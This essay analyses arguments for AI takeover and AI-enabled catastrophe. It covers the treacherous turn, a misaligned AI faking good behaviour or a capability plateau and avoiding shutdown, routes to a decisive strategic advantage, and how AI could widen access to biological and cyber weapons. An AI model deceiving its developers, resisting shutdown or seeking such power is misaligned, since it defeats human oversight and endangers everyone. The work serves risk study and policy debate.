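*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) had already defended the two premises about goals. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine might have no final goal except to calculate the digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different final goals give an AI similar intermediate ones. The machine that calculates pi would have reason to acquire more computers, which would let it calculate more digits, and to avoid being switched off, which would stop it from calculating any.

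Neither thesis depends on rapid progress, since both could be true of a machine that took a century to build. Orthogonality also implies only that bad goals are possible, not that they are likely. Speed matters mainly to the claim that the first superintelligence could overpower all the others. The philosopher John Danaher calls this the first mover thesis in a summary for IEET, a technology-ethics institute.

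Bostrom argues that developers could test the system and still not notice that its goals were bad. A weak AI with bad goals has a reason to behave well, since its developers would otherwise retrain it or shut it down. It therefore cooperates until it is strong enough to win, so its developers can learn little from good behaviour in tests. Bostrom calls the AI's eventual change in behaviour the "treacherous turn".

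### Where the argument relies on a jump

In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski (2019) argues that Bostrom's book assumes a sudden jump in AI ability (a discontinuity) and that three steps of its argument rely on this assumption.

The argument that one AI system could gain a decisive strategic advantage depends on rapid progress. To take over the world, an AI has to defeat other AI systems as well as people. If progress is gradual, the second-best system is usually only a little worse than the best, and its owners can use it to fight back. According to a reader's summary posted with Adamczewski's analysis, a decisive advantage depends on the gap between the best AI and the next best, while more gradual ways of losing control depend on the gap between AI and people.

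Another claim is that people can't solve the problem by trial and error. Engineers normally learn from failures, but if AI jumps from harmless to capable of killing everyone, nobody would survive the first serious failure to learn from it.

The treacherous turn also depends on a jump in ability. If the ability to deceive grows gradually, some AI systems that are still bad at deception will try to deceive their developers and get caught. A jump would skip the stage when these attempts fail.

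*Continuity Assumptions* (Kulveit, 2022) extends this analysis to a wider set of arguments. An apparent jump in ability on a graph may be a true discontinuity or just a very steep slope, and a slope always includes systems of intermediate ability. Developers could, for example, repeatedly test a model during training on tasks designed to reveal deception. If ability grows continuously, the model won't go from being very bad at deception to being dangerously good at it in a single training step, so developers will get some warning and can try out remedies on a system that is not yet deadly.

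Kulveit applies this to MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, and claims that discontinuity is a strong component of thirteen of them.

Point 3 is that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system that would kill everyone if it were misaligned. Yudkowsky accepts that weaker systems can teach us a lot beforehand, but thinks nearly all the danger comes from having no second chance. If progress is continuous, the last systems too weak to kill everyone closely resemble the first ones that could, so lessons from the weaker systems are more likely to carry over. But even with continuous progress, there is still a first system that could kill everyone.

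Yudkowsky's point 13 is that many problems won't appear at all in safe systems. His example is an AI that deliberately looks well behaved to fool its programmers. If this problem is about average in how early it appears, around half of the others will first appear after AI has started to deceive people. But that estimate rests on a guess that deception is average, so it isn't evidence of how many problems will come late. Kulveit also thinks crude forms of late problems should show up early.

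Point 6 is that whoever first controls a powerful AI must use it for a "pivotal" act, one drastic enough to prevent everyone else from building a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky's deliberately exaggerated example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. This makes sense if AI jumps from being too weak to help to being strong enough to change everything. If there is a range of moderately strong systems in between, people could improve their defences in many smaller steps. Kulveit would rather aim for a world in which no single AI can ever kill everyone.

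In practice, a rise in capability that is fast compared with the time people need to react is as dangerous as a literal jump. In the discussion under Kulveit's essay, one reader imagines an AI that trains from the level of a preschool child to superintelligence in 24 hours. The progress is continuous, but nobody would learn much from the systems in between. The same reader expects that people would waste even two years, but calls thirty years "a different game". Kulveit replies that even in the 24-hour case, developers with good automatic oversight could stop the training halfway. Another reader objects that a misaligned AI might fake a plateau at about human level until it was much stronger. The objection is fair, but it assumes that the AI is already good at deception, and they disagree about whether it could get that good unnoticed.

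A person can also take Bostrom's argument seriously while thinking that a jump is unlikely. A comment on Adamczewski's analysis suggests that many people who worry about a jump think its probability is below one half, perhaps well below, and still consider it worth preparing for. That position is reasonable, but it means the risk of sudden takeover can be no greater than the probability of something close to a jump.

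### Fast takeovers with one winner or several

Takeover scenarios differ in whether AI ability jumps suddenly, whether one system takes over or many, and how the systems come to have bad goals. Bad goals can come from outer misalignment, in which developers train the AI towards the wrong objective, such as maximum production, and it learns that objective. They can also come from inner misalignment, in which the AI picks up a different goal from the one it was trained towards. Evolution similarly selected humans for spreading their genes, but they came to want many other things.

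In the scenario most readers remember from *Superintelligence*, often called the "brain in a box", a single AI system rapidly becomes superhuman at everything in a world otherwise much like today's. After this intelligence explosion, the system takes over and nobody can reverse the takeover. It hardly matters whether the misalignment is outer or inner, because in either case the system seeks power and can take it.

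But a fast takeover can also involve several systems. In the "flash economy", a scenario by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, a breakthrough lets several systems become superintelligent over a few months, which is slow enough for the advances to spread between them. The systems agree to divide up the Earth and the space above it, and each runs much of an industry to maximise output. For the first year people enjoy free housing and food. By the second they depend completely on the machine economy, any state that tries to slow it down falls behind, and the systems have made their factories too secure to attack. Eventually the systems use up resources that people need and they don't, such as drinking water and oxygen.

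The flash economy shows that rapid progress doesn't by itself produce a single winner. The progress also has to be local, meaning that one project pulls ahead before its advances reach anyone else.

### Whether a single winner needs a jump

Many people who reject the brain in a box expect something more like the Industrial Revolution, with continuous growth spread across many competitors. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted that picture for the sake of argument, at 10 to 100 times the original speed, and still put the chance that one project could take over the world at 30 per cent or more. (Kokotajlo later co-wrote *AI 2027*.)

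The argument starts from military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and Kokotajlo thinks the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the whole world of 1910. The German example is questionable, since an army sent back to 1910 would soon run out of fuel and spare parts that nobody there could supply. But if a thirty-year lead was enough to beat the rest of the world in the industrial era, a three-year lead should be enough when progress is ten times faster, and a lead of about four months when it is a hundred times faster.

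When progress runs at k times its ordinary speed, a lead of L calendar years equals k × L years of ordinary progress.

| Speed of progress | Worth of a six-month lead | Lead worth thirty ordinary years |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | half a year | 30 years |
| Tenfold | 5 years | 3 years |
| Sixtyfold | 30 years | 6 months |
| Hundredfold | 50 years | under 4 months |

Kokotajlo writes that a six-month lead would be like 15 to 150 years in the industrial era, which implies progress 30 to 300 times faster. But the range of 10 to 100 times gives only 5 to 50 years. If a century of progress takes a decade, the speed-up is tenfold and a six-month lead equals five years, far less than the thirty that the historical examples support.

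A five-year lead might be enough for a takeover if it produced a sufficiently destructive weapon. Kokotajlo notes that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build its first atomic bomb. The United States was the only nuclear power during those years, and it did not take over the world. It didn't try to, so this is weak evidence that a lead of a few years isn't automatically decisive.

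Kokotajlo argues that one project could get far ahead by hoarding its discoveries, even if the rest of the world does more research in total. The project could use its own secret discoveries together with everything its rivals publish, so it wouldn't have to out-invent everyone else combined. This is plausible for AI companies, which already hold back some of their best systems, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

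In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, however, Kokotajlo admits that "my original argument was wrong". The argument confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart and accelerate, the distance between them (the lead in ideas) grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. This is the situation if every project keeps all its discoveries secret. If nine-tenths of a project's progress comes from public discoveries, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars equally. The distance grows only slightly, and because both cars are moving much faster, the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

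A company that is six months ahead at normal speed has half a year's worth of secret ideas. If everyone then speeds up tenfold and the company gains no more secrets, its rivals catch up in about 18 days, because the lead is still only half a year of ordinary progress. For the lead to equal five years of ordinary progress, the company has to stay six months ahead during the fast period, which takes ten times as many secret ideas as it started with.

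Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30 per cent of a project's progress comes from secrets that its rivals never discover, and that the rivals have no secrets of their own. Over three years at tenfold speed, the project gains the equivalent of nine years of normal progress on them. At normal speed, it gains about eleven months. Even at tenfold speed, a project that started level could gain thirty years in that time only if its rivals made no progress at all. This calculation ignores the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the leader's own research, which could make the lead grow much faster. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* accordingly associates an intelligence explosion driven mainly by software with a higher risk that one company or government gains a decisive advantage.

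Secrets also leak. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out. Kokotajlo replies that an entire economy's secrets have decades to leak, while a company has to keep its secrets for only a few years or months, and that spying probably won't become ten times faster just because research does. This is a good point about know-how. Someone who stole the plans for a cotton mill still had to build the mill, but an AI system is a file, so a thief who copies it gets the finished product.

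Rivals could also pool their research against the leader. Kokotajlo doubts that they would manage to, because AI research depends on talented people talking face to face. He adds that a successful coalition would in effect be another single project. This second reply supports his argument less than it seems to, because a broad coalition is very different from one company's AI ruling the world.

Kokotajlo still thinks a decisive advantage is possible, and probably more likely than in earlier periods of rapid progress. He believes that doing 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a company to gain one. He also points out that a company controlled by its own AI wouldn't have to fight the United States if it could take over the government from within, through lobbying, activism and some dirty tricks. The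 company would then need a smaller lead, though nobody knows how much smaller.

### Winning with one crucial ability

Kokotajlo measures an AI's advantage by its general technological lead. Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, argues that a much narrower advantage might be enough, if some ability to attack exceeds humanity's ability to defend itself. Sotala considers a hard (fast) takeoff sufficient for a decisive advantage but not necessary. For example, an AI that was very good at biological warfare and moderately good at logistics might release plagues and then rebuild using drone factories it had bought legally. If attack is easier than defence, a small edge in one such ability could be enough.

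How large an advantage an AI needs to take over depends partly on its goals. An AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi can use cruder methods than one whose goal is to keep living people happy. The AI must also keep running after it takes over, which is difficult while it depends on people to run the power stations. Vadim Kosoy, commenting on Sotala's essay, adds that the protection this dependence gives people will weaken as infrastructure becomes automated. In this respect, slow adoption of automation would make people safer, because an AI that killed them in a barely automated world would also shut itself down.

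*Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) considers what happens when several AI systems could each eventually take over. Rivals can make an early attack more likely, even though no AI can be sure of winning, because an AI that waits may lose to a rival that moves first. Suppose an AI has a 10 per cent chance of success today. In a year the chance would be 50 per cent, but there is a 90 per cent chance that a rival will have acted by then. Waiting gives it only a 5 per cent chance overall, so it does better to attack now.

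This attack fails nine times out of ten, but it could still kill millions of people. Sotala therefore defines a "major strategic advantage" as enough power to pose a catastrophic risk to society, meaning a risk of at least ten million deaths. Gradual progress among many competitors makes a single permanent winner less likely, but it may also make failed attempts more common. The argument that failed attempts could be catastrophic doesn't require any AI to be far ahead of the others.

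### A sharp takeoff from a new kind of AI

Some researchers still expect the brain in a box. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) predicts that a small group will develop superintelligence with almost no warning, in a world not wildly different from today's. He doesn't think it will come from large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, though he estimates that more than 95 per cent of people working on AI safety and governance expect those models to lead smoothly to superintelligence.

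Byrnes argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has yet discovered. His main evidence is the human brain. Its outer layer, the cortex, consists of about a hundred million similar units and seems to run more or less one learning algorithm throughout. With this one design, people went from living on the African savannah to inventing farming, computers and rockets. Once somebody discovers the core, Byrnes expects one gaming graphics card to have about enough computing power to train and run a human-level system.

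On this view, most of the work in building superintelligence is getting a new kind of AI to do anything impressive. Going from there to superintelligence might take between zero and 30 person-years of research, compared with the millions that Byrnes attributes to *AI 2027*, and no more than about two calendar years. It might even happen within a single training run. Byrnes compares this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system that learned by playing against itself. Making such a system as good as a skilled human took a lot of work, but making it far better took very little more.

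Self-improvement is optional here. Bostrom's formula for the speed of a takeoff is

rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ difficulty of improving the system.

Most people who predict a fast takeoff expect AI researchers to increase research effort enormously. Byrnes expects further progress to be easy once someone has the right algorithm, so a few people could do all the work.

Another argument for a large leap past human level is based on hardware speed. As *The Problem* points out, transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, so an AI that matched the best human thinkers in every skill would also be much faster than they are. Sceptics reply that developers will use this speed to make up for AI's other weaknesses before it matches people in every skill, which would make progress more gradual. Byrnes answers that gradual progress requires something that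 is slow to improve, and that he can't see what it would be.

A long reply posted under Byrnes's essay suggests that the answer is the efficiency of the algorithm. The first versions of a new kind of AI would probably be far less efficient than the brain, so they would first become useful on huge clusters of chips, and developers could combine them with language models. On this account, someone would automate much of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The reply also notes that chess and Go programs took many years to progress through the range of human skill, and estimates that a system like AlphaZero needs 30 to 300 times more computing power to be strongly superhuman than to match a skilled human.

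The reply seems stronger than Byrnes's case. The brain shows that an efficient learning algorithm exists, but not that researchers will find its last pieces within a year or two. Events have also weakened one of his supporting claims, that language models would remain research tools in the same category as Google. He used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a valuable discovery that people had long sought without success, and Claude helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026. This makes language models look much more like researchers than like a search engine, though it doesn't show that they will reach superintelligence. They might find Byrnes's simple core themselves, in which case his sharp takeoff could come sooner than the 5 to 25 years he expected.

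### Which versions depend on speed

Bostrom's version depends on speed. If AI takes decades to go from human ability to far beyond it, rivals will probably have comparable systems and developers will see failed attempts at deception, so the remaining premises no longer lead to a single AI ruling the world. This version fails without a feedback loop, because it relies on AI improving itself. It also fails without parity, since an AI that can't replace researchers can't keep such a loop going. Slow experiments wouldn't stop an intelligence explosion in software. They would make it harder for the AI to invent new weapons afterwards, but it could still hack computers and manipulate people. Slow diffusion wouldn't prevent the explosion either, though it would leave the AI dependent on human workers for longer.

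Kokotajlo's version doesn't need a jump, but it is also speed-dependent, because at normal speed a six-month lead amounts to only six months of progress. A weaker form of the argument could hold without a feedback loop. Forethought expects a century of progress in a decade even without the loop, and at that rate a six-month lead amounts to five years of normal progress, if the project can maintain it. Slow experiments would weaken the argument more, because a military lead requires building and testing weapons. Sotala's version is only speed-sensitive, because a dangerous edge in one ability could arise during slow progress, but the world would have longer to prepare a defence.

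Byrnes's version depends on a very rapid rise in AI ability, but it doesn't require science to have sped up beforehand. A small group might still find the missing algorithm even if language models stalled short of parity with human researchers, the feedback loop failed and businesses ignored AI for twenty years. Only the strongest form of the no-parity failure, in which no kind of AI ever matches human researchers, would rule it out. A disappointing decade for today's AI companies should therefore reduce fear of Bostrom's scenario much more than fear of Byrnes's.

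## New weapons and wider access to existing ones

AI could contribute to a catastrophe without seizing power, because people could use it to make weapons. The "catastrophic tools" argument is that AI will both speed up the invention of dangerous technologies and widen access to them. Only the claim about invention depends on scientific compression. AI could widen access without any new discovery, for example by guiding an amateur through making a weapon that governments first built decades ago.

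AI Impacts lists two objections to the argument. The first is that developing a catastrophic technology doesn't make its use highly likely. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which supports this objection. But deterrence, which works on governments with cities to lose, may not work on a cult or a lone attacker, so the objection weakens as access widens. The second is that weapons capable of causing extinction may not be feasible soon, even with fairly advanced AI. This objection applies to inventing new weapons, where the speed of science matters most.

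### Weapons that nobody has built yet

Forethought lists engineered pathogens, drone swarms, much larger nuclear arsenals and atomically precise manufacturing among the destructive technologies that rapid progress might bring. Some of these depend on rapid progress much more than others.

The argument about engineered pathogens depends least on rapid scientific progress. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of everyone in Europe, and Forethought thinks an engineered disease could spread faster, resist treatment and kill nearly everyone it infected. It is unknown whether one pathogen could combine all these properties. But biologists have been getting better at altering microbes for decades, so slow progress would mostly delay this danger rather than remove it. AI has also started to contribute to this work. According to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim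 and Owens, 2026), a Stanford team reported in August 2026 that it had used generative AI to design a synthetic virus, the first organism not found in nature to be designed with this technology.

Drone swarms depend more on manufacturing than on science. Forethought writes that one lethal, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar. This is plausible, since eight billion drones of ten cubic centimetres each would fill a cube about 43 metres on a side. But factories making a million drones a day would need about 22 years to produce that many, and nobody could keep such a project secret that long. The scenario is frightening mainly if production speeds up enormously. Forethought expects that it would, in an "industrial explosion" in which robots build factories that build more robots.

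The same is true of the largest nuclear arsenals. Forethought considers a catastrophic nuclear winter unlikely even after a full exchange of today's weapons, but much more likely if arsenals were orders of magnitude bigger. An industrial base that grows at 3 per cent a year takes about 230 years to become a thousand times larger. States could spend more of their existing industry on warheads, as the superpowers did during the Cold War, when stockpiles were several times larger than they are now. That would make a nuclear war worse, but it is a political choice that has little to do with AI.

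Atomically precise manufacturing means building objects by guiding individual molecules into place. Living cells do something like this when they assemble proteins, so some version is possible. But this doesn't show that a general-purpose machine could print medicines, computer chips or self-copying weapons, and nobody knows how many years of research it would take to build one. Someone who expects ordinary rates of progress can reasonably ignore such a machine for now.

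### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria are the best case for testing how faster scientific progress would change the risk, because scientists have estimated how long it would take to create them. Many of the molecules of life could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium.

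In December 2024, a group of scientists including two Nobel laureates warned in the journal *Science* against building mirror bacteria. Some of them had spent years working towards the technology. At least two members of the group later wrote in Think Global Health that mirror bacteria could be possible within 10 to 30 years and could resist many human immune mechanisms. Ireland (2026) describes the 2024 warning in *Danger in the mirror* as one of an existential risk to humanity.

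Later statements mostly support the warning but disagree about how soon mirror organisms could be made. In February 2026 the World Health Organization said that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm to people, animals and plants, although no self-replicating mirror organism exists, according to ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026). Researchers are getting closer to making such cells, according to the subtitle of Scientific American's *Deadly ‘reverse’ cells can destroy us unless scientists stop them*. By contrast, the molecular biologist Ting Zhu, whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules, says in MIT Technology Review's *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (April 2026) that mirror organisms are "far beyond the reach of present-day science".

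Zhu's doubts are well founded. BBC Science Focus reports that researchers can make mirror versions of some biological molecules, but not of the very complex structures that assemble the other parts of a cell. Even the many biologists trying to build an ordinary cell from scratch have not produced one that lives and copies itself. It is also unclear how well mirror bacteria would survive in the wild, where much of the food would have the wrong handedness for them.

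If the estimate of 10 to 30 years is right, though, the first mirror bacteria would arrive between 2034 and 2054, counting from 2024, or roughly 8 to 28 years from now. If the relevant science immediately ran ten times faster, the wait would shrink to between about ten months and three years. At twice the speed, it would be 4 to 14 years. The smaller speed-up is more believable because building a cell takes a great deal of laboratory work, and slow experiments could leave the original dates almost unchanged.

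If the acceleration forecasts are wrong, mirror bacteria will arrive when scientists already expected them. The risk depends partly on the speed of progress, because slow progress gives governments and funders perhaps two decades to agree on a prohibition and prepare defences. The extra years help only if institutions use them, as in the earlier model of the unprotected period.

A ban on creating mirror bacteria is unusually promising because only a few well-equipped laboratories could attempt it. The temptation to create them would come more from medicine than from terrorism. Mirror-image drugs last longer in the body because its enzymes don't recognise them and break them down, and *Scientific American* describes an imagined scenario in which researchers in 2036 turn to mirror bacteria to make such drugs. Voluntary restraint could work well against that temptation while the technology remains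 difficult. If AI and cheaper equipment eventually let thousands of groups try, the danger would come from wider access, and restraint would work much less well.

### Why the number of people with access matters

A simple calculation illustrates why wider access is dangerous even if science stands still. Suppose that N people are able to make and release a particular weapon, and that each has an independent probability p of doing so in a given year. The probability of at least one attack that year is

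1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is one in a million, an invented number, the results are as follows.

| People able to make the weapon | Chance of an attack in one year | Chance over twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 18% |
| 1 million | 63% | almost 100% |

The formula doesn't include a rate of scientific progress, but it makes some doubtful assumptions. People who train for years to handle pathogens may be less inclined to mass murder, or more closely watched, than people who need AI to help them, so p could change as N grows. Many attempts would also fail.

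The more serious limit on the argument from access is how much damage existing weapons can do. A known pathogen could kill millions of people, but Europe survived the Black Death without vaccines, antibiotics or any understanding of germs. Wider access to existing weapons is therefore a much better reason to expect a terrible disaster than to expect extinction. Extinction probably requires a new invention, but the invention doesn't have to come quickly. If mirror bacteria become possible in 2050 after 25 years of ordinary research, and AI has by then made advanced biology easy for millions of people, slow science and wide access together produce the worst case.

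### Whether AI helps novices with biology

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. That score doesn't show whether an untrained person could use the model to do laboratory work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment on that question, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. For eight weeks, participants worked without instruction on tasks that together resemble the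 production of a virus from its genetic sequence.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 people without it (6.6 per cent). Specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. People with AI got further through the procedures, with higher completion at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups nevertheless named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

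The trial's result is real evidence against the idea that a 2025 chatbot could turn anyone into a bioweapon maker, but weak evidence that AI made no difference. Because there were so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core sequence.

AI helped much more with work done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems relevant to security, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Four of the problem sets also had results from experts with only the internet, and the novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them. AI systems working alone often did better than the novices using AI, so the novices sometimes limited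 the results.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found evidence in the trial's chat transcripts and notebooks that bad decisions made at a computer could explain the difference. The more obvious explanation is that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire through practice and find hard to write down. If that is the reason, better chatbots won't help novices much. The paper examined one task that began with a choice of genetic materials, which participants could make entirely at a computer. The original analysis credited 56 of the participants with AI with the right choice, but many had asked for several materials, and only 33 used a correct combination in their last attempt. Four of those 33 then used the wrong method. The AI models had often given bad advice about such decisions.

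That left 29 people who could have succeeded in the hands-on part, and 12 of them (41 per cent) did. If all 60 participants who reached this stage had chosen correctly and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished the task. This estimate is probably too high, because people careful enough to spot bad advice are likely to be careful in the hands-on work too. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle badly worded questions better. The trial's result is therefore already out of date, and a repeat with current models could well find a larger effect.

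Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also argue that the barrier is lower than people think. They argue that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without supervision, while learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years, and that the simplest routes to misuse require only the basic techniques. They note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022.

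The trial partly supports them. More than half of the participants without AI taught themselves to keep human cells alive and growing, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a mentor. But the number of biology graduates is also evidence against them. If so many people have the basic skills and hardly any have attacked anyone, either very few want to or some other part of the process is difficult. AI might remove a difficulty, but it is less clear that it would give people a motive.

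Novices may also be the wrong people to study. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete beginners, because they can ask precise questions and recognise wrong answers. There are far fewer such people than novices, but they would need much less help to become dangerous.

### What the developers conclude

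Anthropic's safety assessments distinguish access to existing weapons from the invention of new ones, almost exactly as the catastrophic-tools argument does. The CB-1 threshold covers AI that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. The higher CB-2 threshold covers AI that could replace the very rare expertise needed to create new ones.

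Anthropic treats its recent models as having crossed the lower threshold. In the system card released with Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic judged that the model fell short of the higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In August, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities they could not find anywhere else. In the September system card for Mythos 5.1, it judged that this model also fell short of replacing rare experts on new weapons, but accepted that it could help with known ones.

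These are a company's judgements about its own products and could be advertising, but the company also restricts its products because of them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered under two names. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on biology and hacking, while organisations must apply to use Mythos for work in those fields. These restrictions turn away some paying customers, which a company would have little reason to do if it only wanted to sound impressive.

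In 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry, even though it had no definitive proof. Such caution makes sense when definitive proof would require an attack.

In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted five potential cases, found between December and August, in which people used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Bettelheim and Owens report that in two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments that make dangerous viruses more capable, work that can also have peaceful purposes. Anthropic took the cases as evidence that researchers associated with hostile states routinely get round its access controls, but not as evidence of an imminent threat.

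Those users were trained and had institutional support. In an Institute for Security and Technology survey of more than 100 security experts, however, the experts thought the chief danger was that AI lowers the barrier for less skilled attackers and states. Seventy per cent believed that AI already meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. So far, the known cases and the laboratory trial both suggest that skilled users are the more immediate problem, though companies are also more likely to notice a suspicious laboratory than a suspicious amateur.

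### Cyberattacks and the open-weight delay

Hacking doesn't involve a laboratory, so an AI system can carry out the whole attack, and the evidence of dangerous ability is correspondingly stronger. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as "High" in this field, and announced in August 2026 that it could no longer rule out the top rating, "Critical". OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

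On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach that level, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). It strengthened the protections against harmful use at the same time. Anthropic's models have improved at a similar pace. In its September system card, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall hacking abilities of any models it had released.

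It is harder to see how hacking alone would kill a large part of humanity. An attack on power grids and hospitals could cause many deaths, but engineers would eventually restore the power. Cyberattacks matter more to the case for catastrophe as part of other scenarios, such as someone stealing a dangerous AI model or a misaligned system breaking out of its developer's control.

Safeguards such as refusals, monitoring and checks on users work only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model, so its developer can't monitor how people use it or withdraw it, and users can retrain it to stop refusing. Dangerous abilities therefore become widely available when open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones.

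In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write that open-weight models are only months behind the most capable closed ones.

If the delay were six months, for example, an open-weight model would match the hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra in about March 2027. The usual delay is only a rough guide for any single model, and governments might stop a developer from publishing an open-weight model. But the example doesn't assume any improvement in the best models. Even if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stopped making progress, other developers could still catch up with their existing models.

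The delay gives defenders a warning period, and faster AI progress gives them more to prepare for in that time. OpenAI's models moved from High to Critical between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. If progress were a quarter as fast, AI ability would rise much less during the same warning period, and defenders would more often have dealt with one problem before the next arrived. The proliferation argument therefore depends on how quickly AI ability improves, but not on progress in physics or medicine.

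### Resilience or restriction

Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to affect jobs and the wider economy slowly, because firms have to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulators before AI changes much. They do not apply this argument to misuse, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their case about misuse depends instead on the balance between attack and defence.

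This is an important concession from two of the leading sceptics of rapid change. A bank may need five years to reorganise around a new AI system, while a criminal can start using it the day it is released. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly therefore can't infer that misuse will also be slow.

Kapoor and Narayanan propose resilience, which means making society better at withstanding and recovering from attacks, whatever their source. They contrast this with nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. Nonproliferation worked tolerably for nuclear weapons because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent constraint, since the basic techniques are widely known and competitors match the best models within months. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore expect that nonproliferation would require ever stricter controls on what companies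 may publish and researchers may share. If a breakthrough then made powerful models cheap to train, a society that had relied on those controls would have no other protection.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is computer security. When early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, companies paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and distributed repairs faster. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. Automated tools that anyone could download for free have long found certain flaws on a scale no human could match. These tools helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had better access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful, and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

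The precedent fits AI-assisted hacking fairly well, although the older tools only found flaws and a Critical model can also work out how to exploit them and carry out the attack. It fits biology much less well, because scientists who discover a weakness in the human immune system can't send out a repair the way a company can fix every copy of its software within days of finding a flaw.

For biology, Kapoor and Narayanan would therefore protect the steps between a plan and an attack. An attacker still needs materials, equipment and skill, so companies that make genetic material could screen their orders better, authorities could track dangerous supplies, and trusted experts could look for gaps by testing how far they could get with AI's help. These measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI. But Bettelheim and Owens report a warning from academic researchers that AI could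 help people evade the screening. Forethought suggests further defences that don't depend on identifying the attacker, such as germ-killing ultraviolet light indoors, stockpiles of protective equipment and systems that detect new diseases early.

The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan about jobs but not about risk. By their account, he thinks AI differs from earlier general-purpose technologies because its abilities emerge in ways that even its developers don't foresee. He therefore thinks it could quickly become dangerous in many new fields, and that this justifies extraordinary government action, including limits on which products companies may sell.

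Kapoor and Narayanan reply that such action restricts people who have done nothing wrong because of harms that may never happen, and tends to bypass the normal checks on government. They point out that in the 1990s the US government tried to restrict encryption software, which later made online banking possible. They also fairly object that Thompson doesn't specify which restrictions he wants. But his central point still holds. Resilience requires some idea of the threat, and a hospital can't prepare for an ability that nobody knew a model had until after its release.

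The two approaches conflict less than the debate suggests. Kapoor and Narayanan grant that testing models before release, or briefly limiting access to them, could give defenders time to prepare. If restrictions can provide only a few months, that time is valuable only if defenders use it for work such as repairing hospital computers.

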